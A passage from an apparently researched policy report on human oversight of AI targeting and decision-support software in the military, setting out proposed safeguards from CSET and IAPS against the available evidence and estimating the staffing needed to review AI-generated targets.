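Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined system that comes close to this. It gives each target a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. When the user asks for options that use only assets already in the area, it shows that the available munition has a larger blast radius. But their example doesn't include the conditions in which the confidence levels were tested, and without those an officer can't tell whether the system is still right about 90% of the targets it rates at 90%.

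The closest test of such labels is Kahn and colleagues' experiment, which included a one-sentence statement about testing. No experiment described here has tested whether a label with a full set of conditions, differences and sources helps officers reject the right recommendations.

### Proposed safeguards for military decision support

Other proposals concern the organisation around the software. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends five measures for commanders, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways make recommendations to the Pentagon. They point out that its main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets or plans. Both publications argue for their measures without reporting trials of them, but some related evidence exists:

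| Measure | Proposed by | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system | CSET | None from trials |
| Operators train, and those involved in lethal operations pass examinations | CSET; IAPS proposes training | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but nobody assigned people to the groups at random |
| Units recertify regularly and share performance data | CSET | The sepsis model's results varied between hospitals, so one test is not enough |
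| A responsible AI officer documents flaws and user mistakes | CSET | None from trials |
| A named person is accountable for each engagement, and operators review every AI-generated target at each stage | IAPS | None from trials |
| The system keeps a readable record of its reasoning | IAPS | Reading a model's reasoning did not help physicians with rare blood diseases |
| Developers stress-test systems in realistic simulated operations | IAPS | DASH exposed errors in plans, but did not isolate changes in conditions |

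Setting the context for use takes little effort and is the measure closest to the operating conditions that EASA asks for. An order limiting use to "clear sky only" would have stopped the drone recommendation. This measure works only if someone has already found the system's limits, which is the purpose of the stress tests.

An army that reviews every target faces the same problem as Waymo's assistants. Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in the campaign against Iran, in three ten-minute stages each would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. With fewer people, the army would have to delay strikes or shorten the reviews. An army that adopts this rule therefore also has to limit how many targets its software can put forward in a day.

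Incident records have a similar practical weakness, because they may not reach the people who need them, as reportedly happened with the analyst's note about the Minab site. A responsible AI officer would need the authority to add such a note to the targeting database, or to suspend the site's entry until someone had checked it.
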